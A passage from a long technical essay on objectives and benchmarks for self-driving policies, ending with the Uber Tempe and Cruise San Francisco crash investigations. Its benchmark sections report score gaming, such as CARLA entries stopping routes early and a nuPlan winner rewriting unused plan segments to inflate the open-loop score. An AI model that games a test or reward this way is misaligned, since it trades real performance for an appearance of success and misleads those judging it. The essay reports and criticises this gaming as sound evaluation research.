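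In tests on recorded simulator data, the model passed 97.6% of rule checks, up from 92.9%, so failures fell by about two-thirds. It did not violate the giving-way rule, but the test was open-loop.

The reward averages the rules instead of ranking them. Each applicable rule counts as +1 if the car obeys it and −1 if it doesn't, and a small bonus grows with the share of rules obeyed. An action that keeps a safe speed and distance but fails to give way to a pedestrian earns 0.37 from the rules, while one that gives way but breaks the other two rules earns −0.32. A rulebook that put pedestrians first would rank the second action higher.

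Perception errors can also distort the scoring. A separate vision-language model determines from the image which rules apply. If it misses a pedestrian at a crossing, the giving-way rule stays inactive, and only the penalty for departing from the expert's action can discourage the driving model from continuing. The same kind of check produced the final pass rates, so they could also leave out such failures.

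Even a correct set of ranked rules can fail if the planner doesn't look far enough ahead. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a car overtaking a long truck on a road with a no-overtaking sign further ahead. A planner that considers only the next few seconds doesn't detect a violation until the car is close to the sign and has no room to pull back in. The paper combines a ranked rulebook with reinforcement learning so that the car can anticipate the sign.

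Another approach is to restrict what the policy may do. Gu describes a safety shield, in which software searches a model of the scene for every action that avoids collisions and keeps the car on the road. The policy can then learn, through reinforcement learning, to choose the most efficient of these actions. The search time grows exponentially with the length of the drive, so for now the method suits short, simple scenes. It also depends on accurate sensor data.

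### Written rules and unwritten conventions

Explicit rules can cover distinctions that a reward leaves out, such as right of way, which Sisask and colleagues' reward didn't include. RSS partly covers right of way by treating a car on a side road as keeping a safe distance if it could still stop before entering the main road. Rules also make investigation easier, because a log can show, for example, that the required gap was 45 metres and the actual gap was 40.

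Much of good driving isn't written down, though. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the rule that a car may merge only if nobody else has to adjust, because it would block traffic in most places. They also give "the allowed speed for this road times 110%" as an example of a target a planner might use. A hand-written planner can therefore copy the human habit of speeding as easily as an imitation learner can, but the choice is visible in its code.

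Censi and colleagues sensibly suggest that designers write the safety rules and rank them highest, while the software learns details such as the usual clearance around parked cars from local drivers. As long as the ranking holds, those details can't override safety, even if the training data are bad. Someone still has to rank the rules correctly for every situation, and Waymo's recalls over school buses and closed freeway lanes suggest how hard that is.

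## Test scores that misjudged driving policies

Crashes on public roads are too rare to show whether a new reward, teacher or set of rules has improved a policy, so researchers need a quicker test. The test's score is a proxy for good driving, just as a reward is. Researchers keep the versions that score well, so a flaw in the score can change how a car drives even if nobody trains on it directly.

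Open-loop tests, which only compare planned paths with recorded ones, are faster than closed-loop tests. Closed-loop tests let the policy drive, which exposes compounding errors, but they can take hours per policy and require simulating how other road users would have responded.

### Planning on nuScenes without cameras

nuScenes is a public set of about 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. Its usual planning score is the L2 error, the straight-line distance between the planned and recorded positions over the next three seconds. A second score counts planned paths that overlap another road user.

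In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) used these scores to evaluate a planner with no cameras or lidar. Its 21 inputs gave only the car's recent path, speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight.

| Planner | Camera images | Average L2 error | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Yes | 1.03 m | 0.31% |
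| VAD | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.14% |
| Past path only | No | 0.97 m | 0.49% |
| Past path, speed, acceleration and command | No | 0.29 m | 0.19% |

VAD, another camera-based research system, received the car's speed and past motion as well as images, but the planner without sensors still had the lowest error. VAD had fewer collisions than that planner, by only two or three samples out of 4,819. The collision check was also crude. It divided the road into half-metre squares, and at that resolution about 2% of the human drivers' paths counted as collisions, although none of the drivers had hit anything.

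The command revealed part of the path the policy had to predict. Following common practice, Zhai and colleagues set it to "turn left" whenever the recorded car moved more than 2 metres to the left in the next three seconds. Adding the command to the policy's inputs cut the error from 0.35 to 0.29 metres.

Easy driving explains much more of the sensorless planner's low error. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that the car goes straight in 73.9% of the nuScenes data, so continuing as before is usually close to what the driver did. Their version of the planner did not use the car's past path, which a human driver had produced, and its error still averaged only 0.35 metres.

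They then replaced all of VAD's camera images with blank ones. Its detection score fell to zero, but its planning error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they kept the original images and halved the speed reading, the error rose to 3.19 metres. VAD had learned to plan mostly from its own speed, a shortcut much like those that cause causal confusion, and the L2 error did little to reveal this.

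Averaging hides this kind of failure. Suppose a planner is off by 0.2 metres in 95 scenes and by 3 metres in the five where the driver brakes for someone. Its average error is 0.34 metres, so it scores better than a planner that brakes every time but is always off by 0.4 metres.

Li and colleagues proposed another measure, the share of planned paths that cross the edge of the road. The camera-based systems did better than the sensorless planner on this measure. When given the car's speed, UniAD had a rate of 1.59% and VAD 2.47%, compared with 2.93% for the sensorless planner. But this measure is also easy to satisfy. When VAD's speed reading was set to zero, it planned to stand almost still, and its rate fell to 1.23%.

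The edge-of-road measure also showed a case of tuning to the score. In Li and colleagues' tests, UniAD's hand-written final step for avoiding other road users cut the average collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51%, but the share of paths that crossed the edge of the road rose from 1.72% to 7.83%. Neither the step nor the scores researchers were reporting included a term for the edge of the road.

### Open-loop and closed-loop rankings on nuPlan

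nuPlan gives planners the exact positions of everything in the scene, so sensor error plays no part. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared its open-loop score, which measures closeness to the human driver's path over eight seconds, with its closed-loop scores for actual driving.

| Planner | Method | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
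|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Imitation | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver | Imitation | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Imitation | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM | Hand-written rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules with a learned correction | 84 | 93 | 92 |

PDM-Open is a small network that receives the centre line of its route and the car's own motion, but no information about other vehicles. It had the best open-loop score but drove badly. IDM, a car-following formula more than 20 years old, drove better than every purely learned planner in the comparison. In one scene, IDM chose a different lane from the human driver, which ruined its open-loop score but did no harm on the road. PDM-Open predicted the correct lane in that scene, then drifted off the road as its errors accumulated.

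Changing a single setting could move the two scores in opposite directions. When Dauner and colleagues cut IDM's maximum acceleration from 1 to 0.1 m/s², its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, but its closed-loop score in reactive traffic fell from 77 to 54.

The 2023 nuPlan challenge ranked entries by the average of all three scores. Dauner and colleagues noticed that the simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of a plan, so they kept those two seconds from PDM-Closed and let a network rewrite the rest to look more like human driving. On their own test set, this doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 and raised the three-score average from about 76 to 90, without changing how the car moved. An early version won the challenge with 90, and the runner-up scored 87. The winner was the best-driving entry, but it would probably have lost without the rewritten plans. Dauner and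 colleagues acknowledged this and advised against using open-loop scores as the main measure of planning.

The closed-loop result has weaknesses too. PDM-Closed simulates 15 possible paths and picks the best with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's score. It also never changes lanes, partly because nuPlan heavily penalizes collisions halfway through a lane change. The reactive traffic also follows IDM, and *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark, warns that this may give the IDM planner an unfair advantage.

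### CARLA and the reward for stopping early

Some closed-loop scores also rewarded bad driving. One was the CARLA driving score, which multiplied route completion by a penalty factor. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each infraction multiplied that factor by a fixed number, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle or 0.7 for running a red light. A car that drives the first half of a route perfectly but would hit two vehicles in the second half scores 50 if it stops halfway and only 36 (100 × 0.6 × 0.6) if it finishes.

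Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out when stopping pays. If each kilometre of driving multiplies the penalty factor by I on average, a car that completes a fraction x of a route L kilometres long can expect a score of roughly

100 × x × I^(x × L)

The driving score multiplies route completion, which grows steadily with distance, by an infraction penalty, which shrinks exponentially. If I is the average penalty factor per kilometre, the score peaks at −1 / ln(I) kilometres, however long the route is. Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated I at 0.43 for their own policy, so the peak was at 1.18 km. On a 10.3 km route, stopping there gives an expected score of 4.2, while finishing gives about 0.02.

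In one test, a trained policy drove CARLA's long validation routes twice, once normally and once with an instruction to stop after about 1.5 km.

| Behaviour | Route completed | Penalty factor | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps driving | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Stops early | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |

The score rose fivefold because the car drove less. On the official test server, none of the leading entries that Zimmerlin and colleagues list completed more than 18.1% of the route on average, and the best score was 6.9 out of 100. They concluded that all the good entries stopped early, whether or not their designers had intended it. Some designers clearly had intended it, since CARLA's organisers said that participants had worked out over time that they scored higher by looking for the best moment to stop than by trying to finish.

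The organisers changed the formula in March 2025. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty factor is

1 / (1 + Σ c × n)

where n is the number of infractions of each type and c is their weight, for example 1.0 for a pedestrian and 0.7 for a vehicle. If infractions come at a steady rate, the score now always rises with distance. It doesn't if the hard part of the route lies ahead. The car that drives a clean first half and then hits two vehicles gets 100 / 2.4, or 42, which is still less than the 50 it would get for stopping.

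The new formula also penalizes later infractions less. Hitting a pedestrian halves the score of a car with a clean record, but only lowers the penalty factor from 0.125 to 0.111 for a car that has already hit ten vehicles. Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed multiplying the share of the route completed by the penalty per kilometre instead, which removes the incentive to stop without reducing the penalty for later infractions. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses their version on long routes.

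Researchers could also misread why a CARLA score had risen. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) found in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* that much of the earlier progress came from two tendencies, though researchers had credited other parts of their designs. Nearly all the best systems steered back towards the next route point after drifting, and they slowed down in uncertain situations because the network averaged several possible paths into one short one.

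### Bench2Drive's short routes

Bench2Drive, which also runs in CARLA, has 220 routes, each with one of 44 types of hazard, from merging to emergency braking. It reports a driving score and a success rate, which is the share of routes finished without any infraction. Zimmerlin and colleagues' formula implies that stopping early on a 150-metre route would raise the driving score only for a policy that hit roughly 13 vehicles per kilometre.

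The sensorless planner that had led on nuScenes did very badly here, with a driving score of 18 and no successful completions on the 220 routes. VAD scored 42 and UniAD 46, with success rates of 15% and 16%. Those results are also poor, but the planners that use sensors now rank above the one that doesn't, as one would expect. This order is the reverse of the ranking by L2 error in Zhai and colleagues' table.

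Bench2Drive's average can hide a weakness. Zimmerlin and colleagues' policy scored 84 overall and succeeded on 83% of the emergency-braking routes, but on only 40% of those that required giving way. When a vehicle approached from behind, the policy could not tell whether it was an ambulance, because it had no rear camera and lidar records only shape. The overall score does not show that the sensors caused this failure.

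Scores from different papers may not be comparable. Some researchers count driving too slowly as an infraction, while others report it separately and allow more time. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), Hydra-NeXt scores 66 under the first set of rules and 74 under the second. The highest score in that comparison is 89, for SparseDriveV2. The student that Nguyen and colleagues trained with the LEAD teacher has reached 95. Test towns in Bench2Drive also appear in the training data, so neither score measures how well the policy would drive in an unfamiliar place.

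### What the NAVSIM score rewards

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a compromise between the two kinds of test. The policy sees real camera images and plans once, for four seconds. A simulator then moves the car along that plan while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. *S2Planner* (2026) points out that the policy never gets to plan again, so the test can't measure how it drives over longer periods or among people who react. For each scene, the score is

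no-collision × drivable-area compliance × (5 × progress + 5 × time-to-collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each term lies between 0 and 1. Progress compares the car's distance along the route with a safe upper estimate from PDM-Closed, and time-to-collision penalizes near-misses. A plan that gets 0.6 for progress and 1 for everything else scores (3 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.83. An at-fault collision with a vehicle or person makes the whole score 0. Some collisions don't count, such as those in which the car was stationary, because the replayed traffic can't brake for the car.

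The score tolerates a surprising amount of risk, even though a collision looks like the worst possible outcome because the first two terms multiply everything else. The third check in Knox and colleagues' audit would reveal this. A plan with full progress and a 40% chance of an at-fault collision averages 0.60, so it ranks above a plan to stay put, which can score 7/12, or 0.58. Slowing from full progress to 0.6 improves the average only if the faster plan would crash more than one time in six, which would be an unacceptable risk for four seconds of driving on a real street.

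The formula applies to single scenes, and *S2Planner* warns against applying it to averages over a whole dataset. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports a score of 94.6 for its camera-only system, DrivoR, which is among the highest published results on the original version. Putting DrivoR's average for each term into the formula would give 93.6. A one-point difference matters when leading systems are only a point or two apart.

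*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduced the current version, NAVSIM v2, which adds a second stage. In this stage, the policy has to plan again using artificial images from positions near the end of its first plan, some of them shifted or rotated. The positions closest to where the car ended up count most, and the final score is the product of the two stages' scores. A policy that can't recover from small deviations therefore loses points.

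The formula within each stage changed as well. As *SparseDriveV2* (2026) sets it out, driving in the wrong direction and running a red light now join collisions and leaving the road as multiplying terms, and the rest is

(5 × progress + 5 × time-to-collision + 2 × lane keeping + 2 × comfort + 2 × extended comfort) / 16

The plan with progress of 0.6 now scores 0.875 in one stage because progress has a smaller share of the weight. If the car is equally slow in both stages, its final score is 0.77.

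NAVSIM v2 also doesn't penalize a policy for breaking a rule that the human driver broke in the same scene. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains that the score's term for that rule then counts as 1, whatever the policy did. This is sensible if everyone has to cross a solid line to get past roadworks, but it also means that a policy can run a red light without penalty in any scene where the human did.

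### Training on the test's own formula

The planner PDM-Closed used a score to choose between its own candidate paths. NAVSIM's designers adopted that score for their benchmark and named it the PDM Score after the planner. Other researchers have since used it as an objective again. *FlowR2A* (2026) builds its training reward from the PDM Score and later tests the policy on the same score.

The training and test scenes are separate, so this isn't cheating. Learning to stay on the road and avoid collisions may also make a policy drive better. But training then pushes the policy towards whatever the formula rewards, including the risk-taking in the calculation above, and the test can't detect a fault that it shares with the reward. PDM-Closed, which has exact information about the scene, scores 89.1 on the original version, five points below DrivoR. That gap isn't enough to conclude that a policy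 using only cameras understands the road better.

A different test can reveal the problem. Li and colleagues would have missed that UniAD drove over the kerb if they had measured only what its designers had optimized.

### Simulated road users and human raters

Dauner and colleagues call replayed traffic too aggressive because it can't react. IDM traffic is too passive because it sticks to the centre of the lane and always gives way to whatever is in front. When a planner drives faster than the human did, objects can suddenly appear in front of it, because the recording includes them only once the human driver's car was close enough to detect them. Braking late for such an object would look like a planning error, although the simulator caused it.

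Waymo's Open Sim Agents Challenge is a public test of simulated road users. Entrants generate 32 versions of the next eight seconds of a recorded scene, and the score depends on how likely the real movements were, judging by those versions. A simulator in which every driver always gives way would lose points wherever a real driver didn't give way. A good score shows that the simulated drivers resemble people in ordinary traffic, but not how they would respond to a policy that drives unlike anyone in the recordings.

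In 2025 Waymo also released a dataset for end-to-end driving that addresses a basic flaw of L2 error, which treats the recorded path as the only good one. People rated several possible paths for each scene, and a planned path gets a Rater Feedback Score based on the ratings of the paths it resembles. A policy can score well for waiting behind a stopped van even if the recorded driver went around it.

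The test is still open-loop, however. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) groups it with nuScenes and treats such scores as supporting evidence, not proof of good driving. The raters may also disagree, as people did about the scenes Chang and colleagues used for ranked rules.

### Whether a high score predicts better driving

Wang and colleagues compared published results for eight systems on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive.

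| System | NAVSIM score | NAVSIM progress | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 45.8 |

The two rankings have a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical order. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 between L2 error and driving score across seven systems, but recalculating it from the figures they list gives −0.14. A useful error measure would have a correlation close to −1, so NAVSIM is the better guide. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* reports a similar result for NAVSIM's second version, whose scores correlated closely with nuPlan's closed-loop scores, while L2 error hardly correlated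 with them.

But with only eight systems, the 95% interval around 0.90 runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.98. Wang and colleagues also report that progress predicted the driving score better (0.83) than the collision term did (0.45), but eight systems are too few to establish that difference.

SafeDrive, the main exception, had the best collision score on NAVSIM but came fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues blame penalties for slow driving, which is doubtful because the Bench2Drive rules they say they used for this comparison report slow driving separately from the driving score. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which both beat it on Bench2Drive. Differences in training data between the two tests could be the cause instead.

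Both benchmarks are simulations, and none of these studies compares a score with crashes on public roads. The scores are also of little use for judging a commercial fleet, because the benchmark and fleet failure rates are too far apart. Nguyen and colleagues' student policy failed one in eight Bench2Drive routes, or about one failure every 1.2 km, although each route contains a hazard and many infractions are minor. Waymo's cars have less than one injury crash per million miles. Even passing all 220 routes would establish, with 95% confidence, only that a policy fails at fewer than one in 73 of these hazards.

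## Two pedestrian crashes involving Uber and Cruise

A crash investigation covers a single event, unlike a benchmark score averaged over hundreds of simulated hazards, but investigators can compare the car's logs with what was on the road. This makes it easier to tell a perception error from a bad objective. Investigators made this comparison after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, and after a driverless Cruise taxi hit a woman in San Francisco in October 2023 and dragged her along the street.

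In both cases the sensors had detected the pedestrian several seconds before the car hit her.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the first crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. It was driving itself at about 45 mph, the speed limit, on a dry, lit road just before 10 p.m. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

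| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
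| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds she was too far across for that to work, and the software detected an emergency for the first time, but it still didn't brake. An alarm sounded at 0.2 seconds, and the car hit her at 39 mph. It had slowed by a few miles per hour, but only for a planned right turn.

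### How the software lost her path

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a "goal" that depended on its classification. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was usually to continue along that lane. But whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

A single position doesn't show which way something is moving, so after most changes of classification the software treated the woman as stationary. At an ordinary walking pace, she would have crossed about 6 metres of road between when the software first detected her and when it identified the danger. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to build a new history of her positions, it assigned her the wrong goal, because it assumed a bicycle would travel along the road and she was pushing hers across it.

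Uber's software assigned no goal to unknown objects and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It gave pedestrians an explicit goal only near a crosswalk. The NTSB links the software's failure to recognise the victim as a pedestrian to this design, which made no allowance for jaywalkers. Yet Uber's test drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber trained those drivers on a closed course with dummies that stepped into the road.

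These are sensor errors in the broad sense, although the sensors were working. The rules about goals and discarding history appear to be hand-written. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the software combined lidar, radar and camera data to classify objects, but doesn't specify whether a trained network did the classifying, so it's impossible to tell how much of the error was learned.

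### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as needing to brake harder than 7 m/s², or with a jerk (the rate at which braking builds up) above 5 m/s³, to avoid a collision. When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The human operator could also take over during that second.

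If the danger remained after that second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The concern was reasonable. Other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months or so, although the NTSB doesn't attribute those crashes to false alarms.

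The delay put a smoother ride and fewer needless emergency stops ahead of an immediate response, and relied on the operator to cover the added risk. In the simple braking rule from earlier, driving on has an expected cost of p × C. If an operator catches a share h of real emergencies, the expected cost of waiting falls to

p × (1 − h) × C

Suppose one alarm in 100 is real and a collision is 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop. Waiting for the operator is then better than braking immediately only if the operator catches more than 99% of real emergencies. In the Tempe car, the operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. If she could catch only the emergencies that began while she was looking up, waiting would do at least 34 times as much harm on average as braking immediately. A false emergency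 stop at 45 mph could cause a crash from behind, but it would have to be about 34 times as bad as assumed here to justify the delay.

Uber also made the operator's job harder. The software gave no warning when it began to suppress braking, so the only alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars.

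### The Board's finding of probable cause

The NTSB found the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road and the automated system, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Phone records showed she was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up one second before it, and started to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. In a later test at the same hour, a police officer driving the SUV could see a stand-in for the pedestrian from 637 feet away, or nearly ten seconds at 45 mph.

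The Board found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks poorly, overseeing its operators weakly and failing to guard against their growing complacency, and it blamed all three on an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The Board found separately that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had made testing on public roads riskier, though the probable cause doesn't name the software's design.

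### What would have saved the pedestrian in Tempe

Correct perception alone would probably have prevented the crash. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks, but it could still predict that a pedestrian would cross if it classified her consistently and measured her speed. When the car first detected her, it was about 107 metres away and could have stopped with gentle braking of 1.8 m/s². By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, it could have stopped within Uber's limits if it had started braking at least about 2.2 seconds before impact.

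Uber later replayed the crash with software from September 2018. In the simulation, the new version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before impact. But that version also had new rules for predicting paths and for braking in emergencies, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of better perception.

A better objective alone would have helped less, because the software recognised the danger so late. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact 1.2 seconds before the crash. The table gives rough estimates of how fast it would have been going when it reached that point if it had started braking immediately.

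| Response from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What the car did | 39 mph |
| Brake at once, within Uber's limits | 31–35 mph |
| Brake at once, with the jerk limit raised to 20 m/s³ | 22–23 mph |
| Full braking instantly, at the most the tyres could manage | Stops just short |

Removing the one-second delay would have made only a modest difference if Uber had kept its jerk limit. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car had only 1.2 seconds left. The last row is optimistic because real brakes take a moment to respond. However, the estimates leave out the extra time a slower car would have given the woman to get clear.

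That extra time mattered when Volvo simulated the crash using the emergency braking system built into its SUV. Volvo tried 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact, and the SUV avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had designed the system to protect pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph, about the SUV's speed at the time.

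The Volvo system was off during the crash. It switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands.

Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when its classification changed and to account for jaywalkers. It also kept Volvo's system on, removed the braking delay, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and allowed hard braking to make a collision less severe. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this is weak evidence that the delay had been unnecessary at 45 mph.

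### The first impact in San Francisco

Cruise commissioned two reports on its crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company had dealt with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent examined the technical cause. Cruise (2024) made both public in a filing with a California regulator, but redacted many details of its software. Exponent relied on data that Cruise supplied. Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors (GM), and Smith (2024) notes that the firm's report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, by the engineer Philip Koopman (2024), combines the timelines from both reports and reaches harsher conclusions about the car.

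The empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, in front of oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. Times in the table are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car touched her.

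| Time | Cruise car's speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 mph | She enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 mph | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −4.7 | 15 mph | She pauses in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | 18.4 mph | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | 19.1 mph | The software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | 18.6 mph | The Cruise car hits her |
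| 1.78 | 0 | It stops |
| 1.83 | Rising to 7.7 mph | It moves off with her underneath |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stops for good |

Until the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car's perception worked well. The software recognised her as a pedestrian, tracked her for more than 35 seconds, and predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But when it planned the car's route, it checked only whether either of them would get in the way, not what might happen if they hit each other.

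Within a second of the Nissan hitting the pedestrian, the Cruise software's tracking of her became intermittent. The software last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, and the car braked because the software had detected something in the road ahead. Koopman argues that it should not have "forgotten" a pedestrian whom another car had just struck a few feet away. According to his account of Quinn Emanuel's report, Cruise staff called tracking a person through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical".

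### Whether the Cruise car could have avoided her

Exponent concluded that the Cruise car may have been unable to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation that the car would have avoided all contact if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before hitting her. The Nissan hit her more than two seconds before that point.

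The deadline came when she landed in the lane, so a car that waited until then would have had to react instantly to avoid hitting her. Better tracking after she landed might only have made the impact less severe. Exponent estimated that a human driver would have taken at least 1.1 seconds to respond and would probably have hit her too.

The car's speed is a separate issue that has more to do with its objective. The car more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way before it arrived. Exponent describes the prediction model as based on deep learning, so this part of the system was learned. The prediction was correct, but Koopman considers the acceleration inconsistent with a California law that requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action as necessary for the pedestrian's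 safety.

By a rough calculation, if the car had stayed at 13.5 mph, its speed when she left its lane, it would have been about 13 metres from the point of contact when she landed, instead of 6.5. It would have stopped at least 3 metres short even if the software had again taken half a second to order braking. This assumes that everyone else would have moved the same way and that the software would have reacted as quickly to an object farther away. If both assumptions hold, a more cautious objective could have prevented the contact without better perception.

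### How a frontal collision became a side impact

After the car made contact with the woman, its collision-detection software had to classify the collision. The software detected the impact, then used the tracks of nearby objects from just before it to determine which part of the car had been involved.

Those tracks were wrong because the lidar had a poor view of the road directly in front of the bumper. Only the woman's leg, bent up and out towards the next lane, was in view. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her and the left front wheel then ran over her.

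Cruise's collision protocol matched the car's response to the estimated severity of the crash. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, and the car would have stayed where it was. A side impact triggered a milder response called an outermost lane stop, in which the car pulls over to the edge of the road. Exponent found that losing the pedestrian's classification made no difference to the response, because the protocol treated everything other than a vehicle or large object as a person.

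The car was already in the outermost lane, so it shouldn't have needed to move even for the milder response. But its map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software didn't treat the car's position as an acceptable place to stop. If the software had located the impact correctly, or if the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

The Cruise car moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them.

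The car eventually stopped because her body resisted its movement, which made one wheel slip. The software treated the resulting mismatch in wheel speeds as a vehicle fault that required it to stop. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

### Choosing between stopping and pulling over

A robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance, and San Francisco officials had already complained that Cruise's cars obstructed emergency crews. Pulling over is therefore a sensible default after a minor collision or a technical fault. Engineers call the resulting stopped state a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the risk is not guaranteed to be minimal.

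After a collision with a person, the case for moving the car is weaker, because the person may be under the car or against it. Cruise's protocol accounted for this only if the software located the impact correctly. A rule that kept the car still after any contact with a possible pedestrian until someone had checked would have prevented the dragging, even with the same perception errors.

The delay could have been short, because Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. By then it was already pulling over. One of them later described seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV". Exponent didn't think a human driver would have made the same mistake, because an attentive driver would have felt the impact and investigated before moving.

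Correct perception alone would also have prevented the dragging, because the existing protocol called for an emergency stop after a frontal collision. The dragging is therefore a clearer case than the first contact, where the car would have had to respond almost instantly even with better perception. The protocol's fixed severity levels and responses suggest people wrote this part of the system by hand. The redactions make it impossible to tell how much of the faulty tracking was learned.

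California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. According to Cruise's summary of the order, one reason was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found that staff had relied on a video to show the dragging, even though several meetings had connection problems, but it found no proof that they had meant to mislead regulators.

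Cruise recalled its software in November 2023 to update the collision detection, which was intended to keep a car stationary after a crash like this one. An update could do that by locating impacts more accurately or by keeping the car still whenever the location was uncertain. Better location estimates would address the error in San Francisco, but only the more cautious rule would protect a pedestrian if the software mislocated another impact.

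## Tesla's chosen driving style and camera-only sensing

Tesla itself described the behaviour that led to its rolling-stop recall of January 2022. It had deliberately programmed some of its cars to drive through certain stop signs without stopping. In the Uber and Cruise cases, investigators had to work out from logs what the software was doing.

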